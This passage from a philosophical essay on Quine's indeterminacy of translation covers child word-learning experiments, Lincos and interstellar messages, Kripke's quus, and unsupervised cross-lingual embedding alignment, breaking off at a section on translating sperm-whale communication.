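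Grammar made little difference. Half the children heard "a blicket" or "some stad", which shows whether the word names an object or a substance, and they did no better than those who heard "my blicket". The researchers also recorded the children at play, and two-year-olds who used "a" and plurals correctly did no better at the task than those who didn't. A preference for whole objects could not explain the results either. When the researchers asked 12 other children which item they would like to play with, they chose the whole object 65 per cent of the time, well below the 89 per cent.

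The task was easy in one respect, because the alternative to the plaster kidney was a handful of broken pieces. Landau and her colleagues had found that two-year-olds chose at random when the alternative was an intact object made of the original material. In an earlier study by Soja, older two-year-olds chose by shape 73 per cent of the time. Soja and colleagues concluded that children this age know that "blicket" names a whole object but aren't yet good at judging which objects are the same kind.

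### English and Japanese

These children had been hearing English for two years, and might have absorbed its distinction between things and stuff before they could use it. Imai and Gentner (1997), in *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning*, therefore repeated the test with English and Japanese speakers, both adults and children aged two, two and a half, and four. Japanese grammar treats all nouns for inanimate things alike, which gave Quine his two analyses of "five oxen". If English grammar teaches children the distinction, Japanese children should lack it.

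By the age of two, both English-speaking and Japanese-speaking children treated a name for a complicated object, such as a wooden whisk, differently from a name for sand arranged in an S. But the two groups differed over simple solid lumps, such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax. Imai and Mazuka (2007) report in *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology* that English speakers extended the name of a lump to other things of the same shape, Japanese adults usually extended it to things of the same material, and Japanese children were evenly split. Speakers of both languages seem to distinguish objects from substances but draw the line in different places.

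Psychologists dispute whether the difference goes beyond words. Imai and Mazuka showed adults the same items without naming them and asked which of two others was "the same". For simple lumps, English speakers chose the item with the matching shape 73 per cent of the time, and Japanese speakers 27 per cent. Li, Dunham and Carey confirmed the difference in five experiments with new nouns, but found none in a sixth without a noun. They thought English speakers were guessing from experience that a new noun probably takes "a". Barner, Li and Snedeker (2010) also question the inference that the two groups perceive objects differently, because it assumes that both groups of children received the same information.

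Whichever explanation is right, the results for the lumps suggest that translators can go wrong by assuming that speakers of another language share their biases. An English-speaking linguist who heard a new Japanese word for a wax kidney would probably take it to mean something of that shape, while a Japanese adult would more often take it to mean the wax. She could discover her mistake by showing Japanese speakers a plaster kidney and asking whether the word applied to it, so this is an ordinary gap in her evidence, not an example of Quine's indeterminacy.

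### Readings that the children's choices allow

The evidence counts against Quine's view of how children come to distinguish things from stuff, but he could give up that view and keep the inscrutability of reference. Here is how several readings of "blicket" fare in the test with the orange wax kidney:

| "Blicket" is true of | Purple plaster kidney | Pieces of orange wax |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney-shaped objects | Yes | No |
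| Stages of kidney-shaped objects | Yes | No |
| Undetached parts of kidney-shaped objects | Yes | No |
| Orange wax | No | Yes |

A child who chooses the plaster kidney shows that she doesn't take the word to mean orange wax. But her choice fits the first three readings equally well. The loose pieces of wax are no longer attached to anything kidney-shaped, so the undetached-part reading excludes them just as the whole-object reading does.

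Research on infants provides better evidence for a bias toward whole objects. Susan Carey, who worked on the "blicket" experiments, argued in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?* (1994) that even young infants have a concept of a physical object, which they use to tell one object from two and to recognise the same object again. In an experiment by Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues, four-month-olds watched a rod go behind one screen and an identical rod come out from behind another, with nothing crossing the gap between them. When the screens came down, the infants looked longer at one rod than at two, which suggests they had expected two.

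This gives Gareth Evans some support. He thought a word should be true of the things whose boundaries its speakers keep track of, and infants seem to keep track of whole bodies before they can speak. It also adds what Chomsky's and Searle's objections lacked, a particular fact about speakers that might settle what their words refer to. Perhaps "rabbit" refers to rabbits because a child attaches the word to a mental record that tracks rabbits. Quine could answer that whatever tracks a rabbit also tracks a connected series of rabbit stages. That is true, but psychologists explain where infants look in terms of bodies alone, without needing to mention stages.

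### Learning a language with leaves and sticks

Linguists have come closer to radical translation than Quine's remarks about chains of interpreters might suggest. Kenneth Pike, an American linguist who trained Bible translators, used to demonstrate it on stage with someone whose language he didn't know. He spoke only Mixtec, a Mexican language, so that neither of them could use English. He held up a leaf, wrote down what the person said, and repeated it to check his pronunciation. Then he changed one thing at a time, showing two leaves or a larger leaf, or dropping the leaf. Within about an hour he would have a blackboard full of words and the beginnings of a grammar.

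Daniel Everett, another American linguist, learned Pirahã in the Brazilian Amazon from people who shared no language with him. In 2013, at the University of Michigan, he gave a demonstration like Pike's, speaking only Pirahã to a Hmong speaker.

The method relies on shared habits at every step. When Pike holds up a leaf, he expects to hear a word for leaves, though the speaker could comment on its colour, its stem, or Pike's odd behaviour. The speaker also has to guess that Pike wants to know what the leaf is called. Both usually guess right, and it is hard to see how they could if they had very different ideas of what is worth naming.

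Quine would not have been surprised, since he thought that people could carry out radical translation. Suppose two fieldworkers learned the same language separately and produced matching dictionaries. Someone who thinks there is one correct translation would say that both had found it, while Quine would say that both had brought the same habits to the task. To decide between these explanations, we would need a competent translator without human habits.

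Everett's work also shows how such habits can mislead. He at first translated two Pirahã words as "one" and "two". In *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008), Michael Frank, Everett and two colleagues described asking speakers how many spools of thread they saw. When the researchers added spools one by one, speakers used the supposed word for "one" only for a single spool. When the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, speakers used it for as many as six. The researchers concluded that Pirahã had no word for exactly one.

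A translator who expects everyone to count could easily have kept the first translation, which fitted what speakers said as the spools were added. The mistake was discovered because someone thought to take the spools away.

### Quine on inborn similarity

Quine held that children could not learn language if they began as blank slates, though he is sometimes thought to have believed that they do. If a parent rewards a child for saying "red" in front of a tomato, the reward can affect what she says later only if some later scenes strike her as more like the tomato than others. She can't have learned all her standards of similarity this way, because she needs some to learn anything. In "Linguistics and Philosophy" (1969), Quine wrote that the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms".

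In "Natural Kinds", published the same year, Quine explained these standards by natural selection. Creatures whose groupings help them predict what happens next are more likely to survive and reproduce. In the 1990s he used the same idea to explain how the linguist and the villager can understand each other without sharing nerve endings. If two scenes seem alike to the villager, they will probably seem alike to the linguist too, because natural selection shaped the standards of both.

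So Quine could accept most of what the psychologists say about inborn standards of similarity and still deny that they fix reference. Two glimpses of rabbits seem alike to a child, but they are also glimpses of rabbit stages. The resemblance explains why she says "rabbit" both times, but not whether the word is true of rabbits or of rabbit stages. Quine would treat a shared preference for whole animals like the linguist's maxim for choosing "rabbit", as a sensible habit that doesn't make the other translation manuals false.

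This is a good answer to the experiments on shape, which are about similarity, but it works less well for the infants and the rods. The two rods looked exactly alike, yet the infants still seemed to expect two, so they must have been using something besides similarity. Quine allowed for further inborn mechanisms, so he could add one that follows bodies. He would then have to say that this mechanism does not settle whether the child's word is true of bodies, even if the best explanation of the mechanism mentions bodies. That is hard to accept for anyone who agrees with Chomsky that linguists, like physicists, may believe their best explanation.

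### Networks that learn from a child's recordings

A neural network that starts with no preference for whole objects can show how much a learner could learn from experience alone. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network to give similar lists of numbers to a video frame and the words someone spoke at that moment, and dissimilar lists to frames and words that didn't occur together. They then tested it on 22 words, such as "ball", by giving it one word and four pictures at a time. It chose the correct picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

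Vong and Lake (2025) extended the work to more than 500 hours of recordings from three children, and the networks learned to match words with objects from each child's recordings. Many early words can apparently be learned without a built-in rule that new words name whole objects. But a picture of a ball also shows the ball's parts, so a network that chooses the picture for "ball" might have learned to respond to the whole ball or to its parts.

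Tests in which two cues conflict show more about what a network has learned. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) altered photographs so that, for example, a cat had an elephant's skin. People chose the label that matched the shape, in this case "cat", about 96 per cent of the time. A standard network trained to label photographs usually chose the one that matched the texture, "elephant". On ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree, its use of the word "cat" would have seemed much like ours.

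Later systems show biases closer to people's, though not always for the same reasons. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues (2025) studied systems that combine images with language and found that they relied on shape more than the image networks inside them did. Rewording the instructions could move one system's reliance on shape between 49 and 72 per cent. Dan Oneață and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained on pictures and spoken words for mutual exclusivity, the tendency to match a new word with an unfamiliar object. Networks trained on one language showed this tendency, as children do, and those trained on two languages generally showed it less, as Lewis and colleagues report of multilingual children. Nobody had built the tendency in, so the networks must have acquired it in training, and other training might have produced a different one.

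### Speakers with another history

The reply explains well why people can learn one another's languages. It depends on the speaker having a similar sense of what goes together, which Quine himself attributed to shared natural selection. Human infants follow things that hold together and move as wholes, and such things matter to creatures that grasp tools and avoid collisions. A creature that lived in a dense fluid and fed by following chemical trails might pay more attention to currents and gradients. A word it used whenever a fish swam past might refer to the disturbance in the water.

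Natural selection would plausibly favour the ability to pick out solid bodies on any planet that had them. Newly hatched chicks, like people, can keep track of objects that disappear behind screens. But chicks and people are both vertebrates from Earth, so they are poor evidence about creatures that are neither vertebrates nor from Earth. For an AI system, a researcher can at least measure which features govern its use of a word, as Geirhos did with the cat, provided she thinks to test them.

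## The reply that mathematics and physics are common ground with any sender

Someone who receives a radio message from another star has less to go on than Quine's linguist, because she shares no surroundings with the sender and can hardly question it. In the NASA essay collection *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*, Vakoch (2014) warns that a signal might take centuries or millennia to arrive, so all communication might go one way. An answer to her question might reach only her distant descendants, or the sender's species might have died out by then.

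The usual remedy is to begin with something the receiver must already know. Anyone who can pick up the message has built a radio receiver, so she can presumably count, measure time, and understand something about radio waves. When the American astronomer Frank Drake began listening for signals in 1960, he tuned to 1,420 megahertz, a frequency that hydrogen emits, because he hoped astronomers on other worlds would think of it too. If sender and receiver both know that 2 + 2 = 4, the sender can use that fact to teach its signs for "plus" and "equals", much as the linguist used the rabbit to learn "Gavagai".

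The mathematician Hans Freudenthal developed this idea into a language called Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, in a 1960 book. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part II* (2026) compares his task with that of a schoolteacher, who teaches mathematics in a language the child already knows. Freudenthal's receivers already know the mathematics and have to learn the language.

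### From pulses to "plus"

In Lincos, a number is at first sent as that many short pulses, and pauses serve as punctuation. Freudenthal (1980), in *Towards a Cosmic Language*, describes a first lesson that goes wrong. The sender transmits 4 POF 2 RIK 6, where POF and RIK are unknown words, and then 2 POF 1 RIK 3. The receiver is supposed to work out that POF means "plus" and RIK means "equals". But POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", so that the first message would be "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". More sums of this form would not help, because *a* + *b* = *c* is true exactly when *a* = *c* − *b*.

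Freudenthal's solution was to teach one word at a time, starting with examples such as "4 RIK 4". RIK can no longer mean "subtracted from", because "4 subtracted from 4" is not a statement. It could mean "equals", but "is at least as large as" and "divides exactly into" would also make every such example true. To exclude them, the receiver has to notice that the sender never transmits "5 RIK 3" or "7 RIK 14", and assume that it would have sent such examples if they were true. Quine's linguist could have asked a villager about those sentences and heard him say no.

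Bassi (1992), in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, describes the later lessons. Binary numerals replace the pulses. The sender introduces variables by transmitting 4 + 3 > 2 + 3, 4 + 13 > 2 + 13 and 4 + 1 > 2 + 1, and then the same formula with a new sign, *a*, in place of the number that changes. The sender teaches "implies" with pairs of formulas in which the second follows from the first, and "and so on" with fractions whose digits repeat forever. Bassi estimates that by the end of the mathematics chapter, the receiver knows about as much as a first-year student of logic.

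### Seconds, metres and hydrogen

The sender and receiver do share the signal itself. To teach its unit of time, the sender transmits a word for duration, a long dash, the sign for "equals", a word for seconds, and the length of the dash in seconds. It repeats this with dashes of other lengths until the receiver notices that the number is always proportional to the length. The sender can then transmit clock ticks on another wavelength, make a noise between two ticks, and report that the noise happened between those times.

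Once the receiver knows how long the sender's second is, she can work out the sender's units of length and mass. She can get the unit of length from the sender's figure for the speed of light, or more precisely from a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Newton's law of gravitation gives her the unit of mass.

These lessons also let her check her translation without help from the sender. If she has misunderstood a numeral or the word for seconds, the wavelengths in her translation will probably differ from those she can measure for hydrogen on her own planet. She has to assume that the sender's physics is about right, but this takes only modest charity, since the sender has built a transmitter.

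The receiver can check a translation only against what she can measure. Quine's argument from theory concerned physical theories that conflict but predict all the same observations. Similarly, two translations might both get every wavelength right but conflict about what the sender thinks light is.

### Overheard conversations

Freudenthal found human behaviour the hardest subject to teach. He proposed a kind of radio play in which characters with names such as Ha and Hi talk to one another about mathematics, because it is the only subject the receiver has learned. Ha asks Hi what 2 + 2 equals, Hi says 4, and Ha says "Right". After many such exchanges, the receiver should be able to guess which signals are names and which mean "says to", "right" and "wrong".

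This is an ingenious substitute for assent and dissent, since the receiver can't question the sender but can overhear characters questioning each other. But approval isn't quite the same as truth. In an example that Bassi reproduces, a character has to find *x* when 4*x* = 10. The questioner rejects 10/4, which is true, and accepts 5/2. The receiver has to realise that the questioner wants the fraction in its lowest terms. Latronico (2008), in *Communication Against Logical Form*, finds the same difficulty in the earlier lessons on questions. "11" and "10 + 1" are equal, and nothing the receiver has learned by then explains why only "11" is a good answer to "What is 10 + 1?"

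Later dialogues introduce promising, forgetting, politeness and games, and Latronico shows how much the receiver has to supply in one of them. The word for "know" first appears in scenes where a character knows an answer because somebody has told him. Then there is a noise, and a character who can repeat it says he knew about it although nobody told him. Asked why, he replies with a new word, which Freudenthal intends to mean that he perceived it. A receiver who has learned that knowing requires being told will think the character has contradicted himself, and she might take the new word to mean that he has. She will revise her translation of "know" only if she assumes that the sender is trying to be understood and had a reason to introduce another word. Davidson's interpreter had a similar choice when the speaker said "Tolo muna" of a goat lying down and chewing.

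Freudenthal acknowledged that the receivers must be "akin to humanity in their mental facilities and development", though they needn't have bodies like ours. Bassi adds that their own language would have to treat context and implication much as ours does. Latronico argues that the lessons illustrate concepts rather than define them, so the receivers must already have those concepts. Umberto Eco (1995), in *The Search for the Perfect Language*, imagines angels who read one another's thoughts and for whom the rules of question and answer would make no sense. Such angels could follow the arithmetic but would not understand the dialogues.

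A sender might get closer to conversation by transmitting software. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, considers including computer algorithms in a message to make it easier to understand. A program could answer the receiver's yes-or-no questions on behalf of a sender who was long dead. But the receiver would first have to learn the programming language, presumably from lessons like Freudenthal's.

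### Plus and quus

Even the arithmetic lessons depend on the receiver continuing a pattern in the intended way. Latronico points out that examples of "=" with the numbers 1 to 5 do not strictly justify using it with 6. Eco calls it "a big assumption" that a receiver who has learned that 2 × 2 = 4 will expect the rule to stay the same.

Suppose the sender teaches "plus" with ten sums: 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 2 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 4, 1 + 3 = 4, 3 + 2 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6, 4 + 3 = 7, 5 + 2 = 7 and 4 + 5 = 9. All ten are true if the sign means addition, but they are also true if it means "quus", an operation that the American philosopher Saul Kripke invented in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. A less peculiar alternative is clock addition, which gives the hour a twelve-hour clock shows if it starts at midnight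 and runs for the first number of hours and then the second.

| Numbers combined | Plus | Clock addition | Quus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 (one of the ten sums) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 and 5 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| 60 and 70 | 130 | 10 | 5 |

The sender could rule out this clock by transmitting 9 + 5 = 14, and quus by transmitting 60 + 70 = 130. But however many sums it sends, a larger clock and a version of quus with a higher limit will fit them all.

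Sending a general law, such as (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*), might work better. Quus breaks this law, although clock addition obeys it. Quadding 50 and 10 gives 60, and quadding 60 and 1 gives 5, whereas quadding 10 and 1 gives 11, and quadding 50 and 11 gives 61. But the receiver has learned from only a few examples which numbers *a*, *b* and *c* can stand for. If she thinks they stand only for numbers up to 28, she never has to quadd a number above 56 when she checks the law, so it holds for quus. She has saved one odd translation by adopting another, just as Quine's linguist could save "rabbit part" by changing her translation of "same".

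The receiver may just have too little evidence, since one more sum could show her that a translation is wrong. Kripke asked what makes it true that someone meant plus, when that person has added only finitely many numbers and will never add the largest ones. His question is closer to Quine's indeterminacy, but unlike Quine, he didn't rely on a premise about behaviour. He allowed the person to search her own mind for the fact that made her mean plus, and argued that she wouldn't find one there either.

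### What simplicity adds

Most people would say that the receiver should choose plus because it is simpler. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky gives a reason to expect that the sender chose plus too. He argued that evolving minds tend to try simple processes first, and that these processes vary very little.

Marvin Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined thousands of the simplest Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that follow a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. Most of the machines stopped, erased their data or got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols longer by one, over and over. Minsky took this to be the beginning of counting, and inferred that any mind that searches among simple processes will find ordinary arithmetic long before it finds something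 slightly different. He applied the idea to words too, arguing that if two meanings are outwardly indistinguishable, one is probably far more complicated, so two speakers will almost surely both have arrived at the simpler one.

This improves on a bare preference for simplicity. The receiver's habit of choosing the simpler translation would be reliable because the same kind of search produced both her concepts and the sender's. Quine would also find it hard to dismiss this habit as something that only the translator brings to the task.

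But what counts as simple depends on the rules one starts with. Mathematicians have shown that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program for a task by at most a fixed amount. A meaning that is enormously more complicated than another in one language will therefore remain so in the other. But quus needs only one more condition than plus, and the fixed amount could easily be larger than that. Minsky's argument therefore works better against enormously complicated translations than against slightly odd ones.

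Clock addition is even harder to dismiss as complicated. Minsky noted that in a number system of this kind, if 139 and 145 were the same number, 4 plus 5 would have to be 3. He called such systems useless for keeping track of real things, which is true for counting sheep but not for tracking hours or compass directions. A computer that stores a number in eight binary digits will also often give 0 as the sum of 255 and 1. A creature that used numbers mostly to follow tides or seasons might think of clock addition first.

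Minsky described his arguments as "very weak" and expected simplicity to fail as a guide to complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways. He still thought simplicity would support Freudenthal's lessons in mathematics and physics, and even the little social scenes, provided the aliens wanted to cooperate.

### Which objects numbers are

A receiver who confused plus with quus could miscalculate a distance from the message. Confusing rival definitions of numbers as sets, such as von Neumann's and Zermelo's, would do her no harm, because they give the same answer to every sum. In "What Numbers Could Not Be" (1965), the American philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded from the existence of such rival definitions that numbers are not sets at all, and that arithmetic requires only a series of things with the right structure.

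The receiver needn't find out what the sender thinks numbers are. When Minsky tried to leave 4 out of arithmetic and repair the damage, he found that he had only renamed the other numbers. Such renaming is a case of inscrutability of reference, which doesn't change the truth value of any arithmetical sentence. Reading "+" as quus does change the truth value of "60 + 70 = 130", so it affects the translation of whole sentences.

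Several discussions of Lincos mention Quine, though usually not as an objection to it. According to Shells and Pebbles, Freudenthal refers to Quine and Bertrand Russell in the introduction to the 1960 book. Latronico uses Quine's logical notation and compares the receiver's revision of "know" to Quine's account of how people revise their theories. *The Cosmic Language* (Lentink 2025), a history of Lincos, has a chapter on the language's place in philosophical debates. Eco contrasts Lincos with Quine's explorer because Lincos, if it worked, would show that someone could teach a language without pointing.

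Eco overstates the contrast, because Freudenthal's pulses are also a way of pointing. Four evenly spaced pulses present both the number four and a length of time. A receiver who took them to mean the length of time would still find every early sum true, since four beats followed by two last as long as six. As with Benacerraf's sets, the mistake would not affect the arithmetic, and Freudenthal's lessons about seconds might correct it.

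### Whether their science would be like ours

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought the remedy assumed too much. In "Extraterrestrial Science", published in the same 1985 volume as Minsky's essay, he argued that a science depends on both the creatures who develop it and the world they study. Creatures with other senses and needs would ask different questions and classify phenomena differently. He suggested that they might even compare quantities without counting them, in which case Freudenthal's first lesson would mean nothing to them.

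However, a species that receives a radio message must be able to pick out a narrow band of frequencies, which requires a circuit that responds to a particular number of oscillations in a given time. It is hard to see how a species could build one reliably without measuring anything. Rescher's argument is stronger when applied to theory, because engineers often make things work before they can explain them. People built steam engines before they had thermodynamics. Aliens might have excellent radios but describe what a radio does in terms we would struggle to recognise.

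Human mathematicians disagree in ways that Lincos would be slow to reveal. Freudenthal had worked with L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, which treats mathematics as something the mind constructs. Intuitionists do not accept that, for every statement, either it or its negation is true. But they accept this for a statement about particular numbers, such as "7 is prime", because anyone can check it. If a sender taught "or" and "not" using only examples of that sort, the receiver could not tell whether the sender was an intuitionist. She might find out when the sender asserted that a claim about all numbers was either true or false, though nobody had proved or refuted it.

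Shells and Pebbles goes further and attributes Freudenthal's starting point to Brouwer, who thought that numbers arise from the experience of one moment giving way to the next. Lincos directly displays only numbers and durations, and the essay suggests that this was not just a consequence of using radio. Latronico gives the simpler explanation that a stream of pulses can't display much else. This seems sufficient, though a debt to Brouwer would not make the choice a bad one.

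Noam Chomsky holds that people are born with the basis of grammar, and he has argued that aliens could share it. "Universal Grammar", a 2023 chapter he wrote with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, proposes that the core of grammar is a single operation that combines two items into one and can be repeated on the result, and that it is simple enough to have evolved elsewhere. The argument is much like Minsky's. Other linguists have doubts. Language Hat's *Alien Linguistics* quotes an account of a discussion in which some thought that a species' body and planet would affect its language more than inborn grammar would. Even if Chomsky and his colleagues are right, the receiver would know something about how the sender builds sentences, but would still have to find out what they are about.

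Dunér (2014), in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, considers mathematical messages of limited use unless their designers also study how minds evolve. He expects any species with advanced technology to be social and able to represent what others think, because such technology requires cooperation. That ability would help them follow Freudenthal's dialogues. But he also expects that we and they would find it hard to share even attention, and harder to share emotions and intentions, which depend on a history the other party doesn't know.

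Vakoch's volume looks for evidence in the decipherment of ancient scripts. In the introduction, he describes a chapter in which Ben Finney and Jerry Bentley question whether we might learn from a distant civilization the way medieval Europeans recovered Greek science from Arabic translations and Greek manuscripts, a comparison popular among people who search for alien signals. Those Europeans could find people who read the languages. Scholars could not decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs until they had the Rosetta Stone, which repeats its text in Greek, and we can't count on having a similar parallel text for an alien message.

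The Maya script is an even better test, because scholars read its mathematics first. By the end of the nineteenth century, they understood Maya numbers and much of the calendar, but this shared arithmetic and astronomy was not enough for them to read most of the remaining signs. That began to change in the 1950s, when the Soviet linguist Yuri Knorozov argued that many of the signs stood for syllables, which let scholars draw on living Mayan languages. In fairness to Freudenthal, he designed Lincos for strangers, whereas Maya scribes were writing for other Maya.

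### Sending a picture

A sender can avoid some of these lessons by transmitting a picture. BBC Science Focus' *Alien contact* calls Drake's approach "iconic", in contrast to the largely symbolic Lincos. In 1974 Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a picture towards M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. The message had 1,679 binary digits and took less than three minutes to transmit, according to The Real Samizdat.

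The number 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73. Drake hoped the receiver would notice this and arrange the digits in 73 rows of 23. The 1s then form a picture that includes the numbers from one to ten, the atomic numbers of the main elements in DNA, a human figure, the solar system and the telescope.

A much smaller example shows what the receiver has to do. Here are the fifteen digits 010111010101101, arranged first in rows of three and then in rows of five, with a square for each 1:

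```
· ■ ·        · ■ · ■ ■
■ ■ ■        ■ · ■ · ■
· ■ ·        · ■ ■ · ■
■ · ■
■ · ■
```

We prefer the arrangement on the left because it looks like a person. A receiver who had never seen anything with two arms and two legs would have less reason to. The Arecibo picture is large enough to contain other clues, such as the orderly sequence of numbers, so she might find the right width without recognising the figure. She would still need a sense that can detect shapes on a surface, and would have to guess that a shape stands for something it resembles. She would also have to ignore relative sizes, since the picture shows a DNA molecule and a human being at a similar scale. The art historian Ernst Gombrich argued in 1972 that people whose ancestors never used bows might not understand the arrow that shows the spacecraft's path on the Pioneer 10 plaque.

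### A Sign in Space

In a project called A Sign in Space, the artist Daniela de Paulis arranged a rehearsal for receiving an alien message. In May 2023, a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message that she and a small group of astronomers and computer scientists had designed as if it came from an extraterrestrial civilization. Radio observatories on Earth recorded it, and the project invited the public to decode it.

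Extracting the message from the radio signal took a week according to the SETI Institute, an American research organization that supported the project, or ten days according to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024). The result was an image of scattered dots that looked like a map of stars. A community of about 5,000 people worked on it for another year. On 7 June 2024, Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter in the United States, submitted the solution.

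In De Paulis's *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, the father explains that he treated the dots as the starting point of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule. After 6,625 steps, the dots formed diagrams of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The diagrams lasted a single step, about a tenth of a second in his simulation. The Independent's *Remember the ‘alien’ signal sent by Mars orbiter?* explains that he could identify the atoms because they appear as blocks of 1, 6, 7 or 8 pixels, the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen.

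The designers confirmed that they had intended amino acids. A real sender couldn't have confirmed this, but the Chaffins would still have had good evidence, because scattered dots are very unlikely to turn into five well-formed molecules by accident. Shared chemistry worked here much as the reply predicts, although human designers had drawn the molecules in a way that human solvers could recognise.

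People did not agree on what the message meant. KVIA, an American television station, reported that the community had identified the amino acids but not what they represented. They might be a greeting, a description of the sender's biology, or instructions for making something. De Paulis said that the solvers had found the ingredients of the recipe and now had to interpret it. The disagreement is weaker evidence of a failure to communicate than it seems, because she never announced a correct answer. According to Green Bank Observatory's *When Aliens Call, Who Will Answer the Phone?*, she wanted the message to have multiple interpretations. A sender with something definite to convey would presumably have tried to be clearer.

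The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote to Freudenthal about Lincos and asked what could prove that someone had correctly interpreted a lost language, such as Etruscan, without a dictionary. He could think of little beyond checking whether the interpretation contradicted itself. He also wondered whether Freudenthal had needed to invent a language at all, since the English text of his book, sent unchanged, might contain enough information for a moderately skilled receiver to work out what it meant.

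## The reply that the structure of a language is enough to translate it

Lederberg suggested that a stranger might work out what an English book means from the text alone. Computers can now do something similar by translating between some pairs of languages without any examples of sentences paired with their translations. They also can't point at a rabbit or ask "Gavagai?", so they rely only on a large quantity of text in each language.

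Quine's linguist questioned the villagers because she didn't expect to learn much by listening. But she was matching sentences with the scenes that prompted them, and a text contains another kind of evidence in the words that tend to appear together. People who write about rabbits also tend to mention grass, burrows and foxes, whatever language they write in. People who think structure is enough argue that these patterns are so intricate that only one pairing of two languages' vocabularies will make them match.

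### Two clouds of points

A program begins by giving each word an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. It adjusts the numbers until words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, the vocabulary becomes a cloud of points, with "dog" near "wolf" and far from "boat". The individual coordinates have no meaning, and a second run on the same texts will produce a rotated cloud, but the distances between the points will be about the same.

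If the distances in two languages are also about the same, we can translate by turning one cloud until it lies on top of the other. Suppose we already know some pairs of words. We put the embeddings of the first language's words in a table *Z*, with one row for each word, and the embeddings of their partners in the same rows of a table *Z*′. Then we look for the rotation *R* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

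‖*ZR* − *Z*′‖²

*ZR* is the first cloud after the rotation. The quantity is the sum of the squared distances between each rotated point and its partner, so it is zero if the clouds match exactly. *R* may also reflect the cloud but can't stretch it. Once we have *R*, we can translate a new word by rotating its point and finding the nearest word in the other language.

A program with no pairs has to find those too, and the distances are its only clue. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" are 2 units apart, "dog" and "boat" 5, and "wolf" and "boat" 6. In another language, "kel" and "tor" are 2 units apart, "kel" and "mip" 5, and "tor" and "mip" 6. There are six ways to pair the words. For each one, we can compare the three distances with their counterparts and add up the squared differences:

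| "dog" | "wolf" | "boat" | Squared differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kel | tor | mip | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| tor | kel | mip | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 |
| kel | mip | tor | 9 + 9 + 0 | 18 |
| tor | mip | kel | 16 + 9 + 1 | 26 |
| mip | kel | tor | 9 + 1 + 16 | 26 |
| mip | tor | kel | 16 + 0 + 16 | 32 |

Only the first pairing fits exactly. But if the three words in each language were all 5 units apart, every pairing would score zero, and we would have no reason to prefer one. Statisticians call a problem identifiable when the evidence and the stated criteria leave exactly one answer, as they do in the first case but not the second.

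In the second row of the table, exchanging "dog" and "wolf" adds only 2 to the mismatch, so small errors in the distances could make the wrong pairing fit better than the right one. Larger vocabularies help, because a thousand words have 499,500 distances between them, and a badly wrong pairing would have to reproduce nearly all of them by coincidence.

A large vocabulary has too many possible pairings to try them all. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) describes a shortcut for embeddings of whole passages. The program sorts each cloud into clusters and pairs the clusters of one cloud with those of the other by comparing the similarities between them, much as we did with the three words. It then describes each passage by its similarity to every cluster, and pairs it with the average of the passages in the other cloud that have the most similar descriptions. It uses these rough pairs to compute a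 first rotation. After applying that rotation, it pairs the points again by looking for near neighbours, computes a better rotation, and repeats.

### Close languages and distant ones

Programs of this kind work well for some pairs of human languages, according to the evidence Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. Guillaume Lample and colleagues (2018) trained one network to rotate the word vectors of one language to match those of another, and a second network to detect which language each vector came from, until the second could no longer distinguish them. For English paired with Italian or Spanish, the resulting word lists were as good as those from programs trained on a dictionary, and sometimes better. Mikel Artetxe and colleagues (2018) developed a more stable method that worked even for English and Finnish. It started by pairing words whose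 similarities to the rest of their own vocabulary were distributed in much the same way.

Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić (2018) reported that Lample's method got almost nothing right between English and Finnish or Estonian, whose words take many different endings. It also failed for English and Spanish when the texts in the two languages were about different subjects. In 2019 Vulić and colleagues tested unsupervised methods on 210 pairs from 15 varied languages, and the methods failed completely for 87 pairs. Methods that started with a small dictionary of 500 to 1,000 words always did at least as well.

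So the distances in two human languages aren't always similar enough, even though their speakers have the same senses and live on the same planet. An interstellar sender's language would presumably differ from English more than Estonian does, and nobody could make its message cover the same subjects as a collection of English texts.

### Sperm whales

Whale communication is a better test of the reply than Estonian, because whales don't share human habits. Project CETI records sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica and hopes to translate what they communicate. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked under what conditions such translation would be possible in principle.

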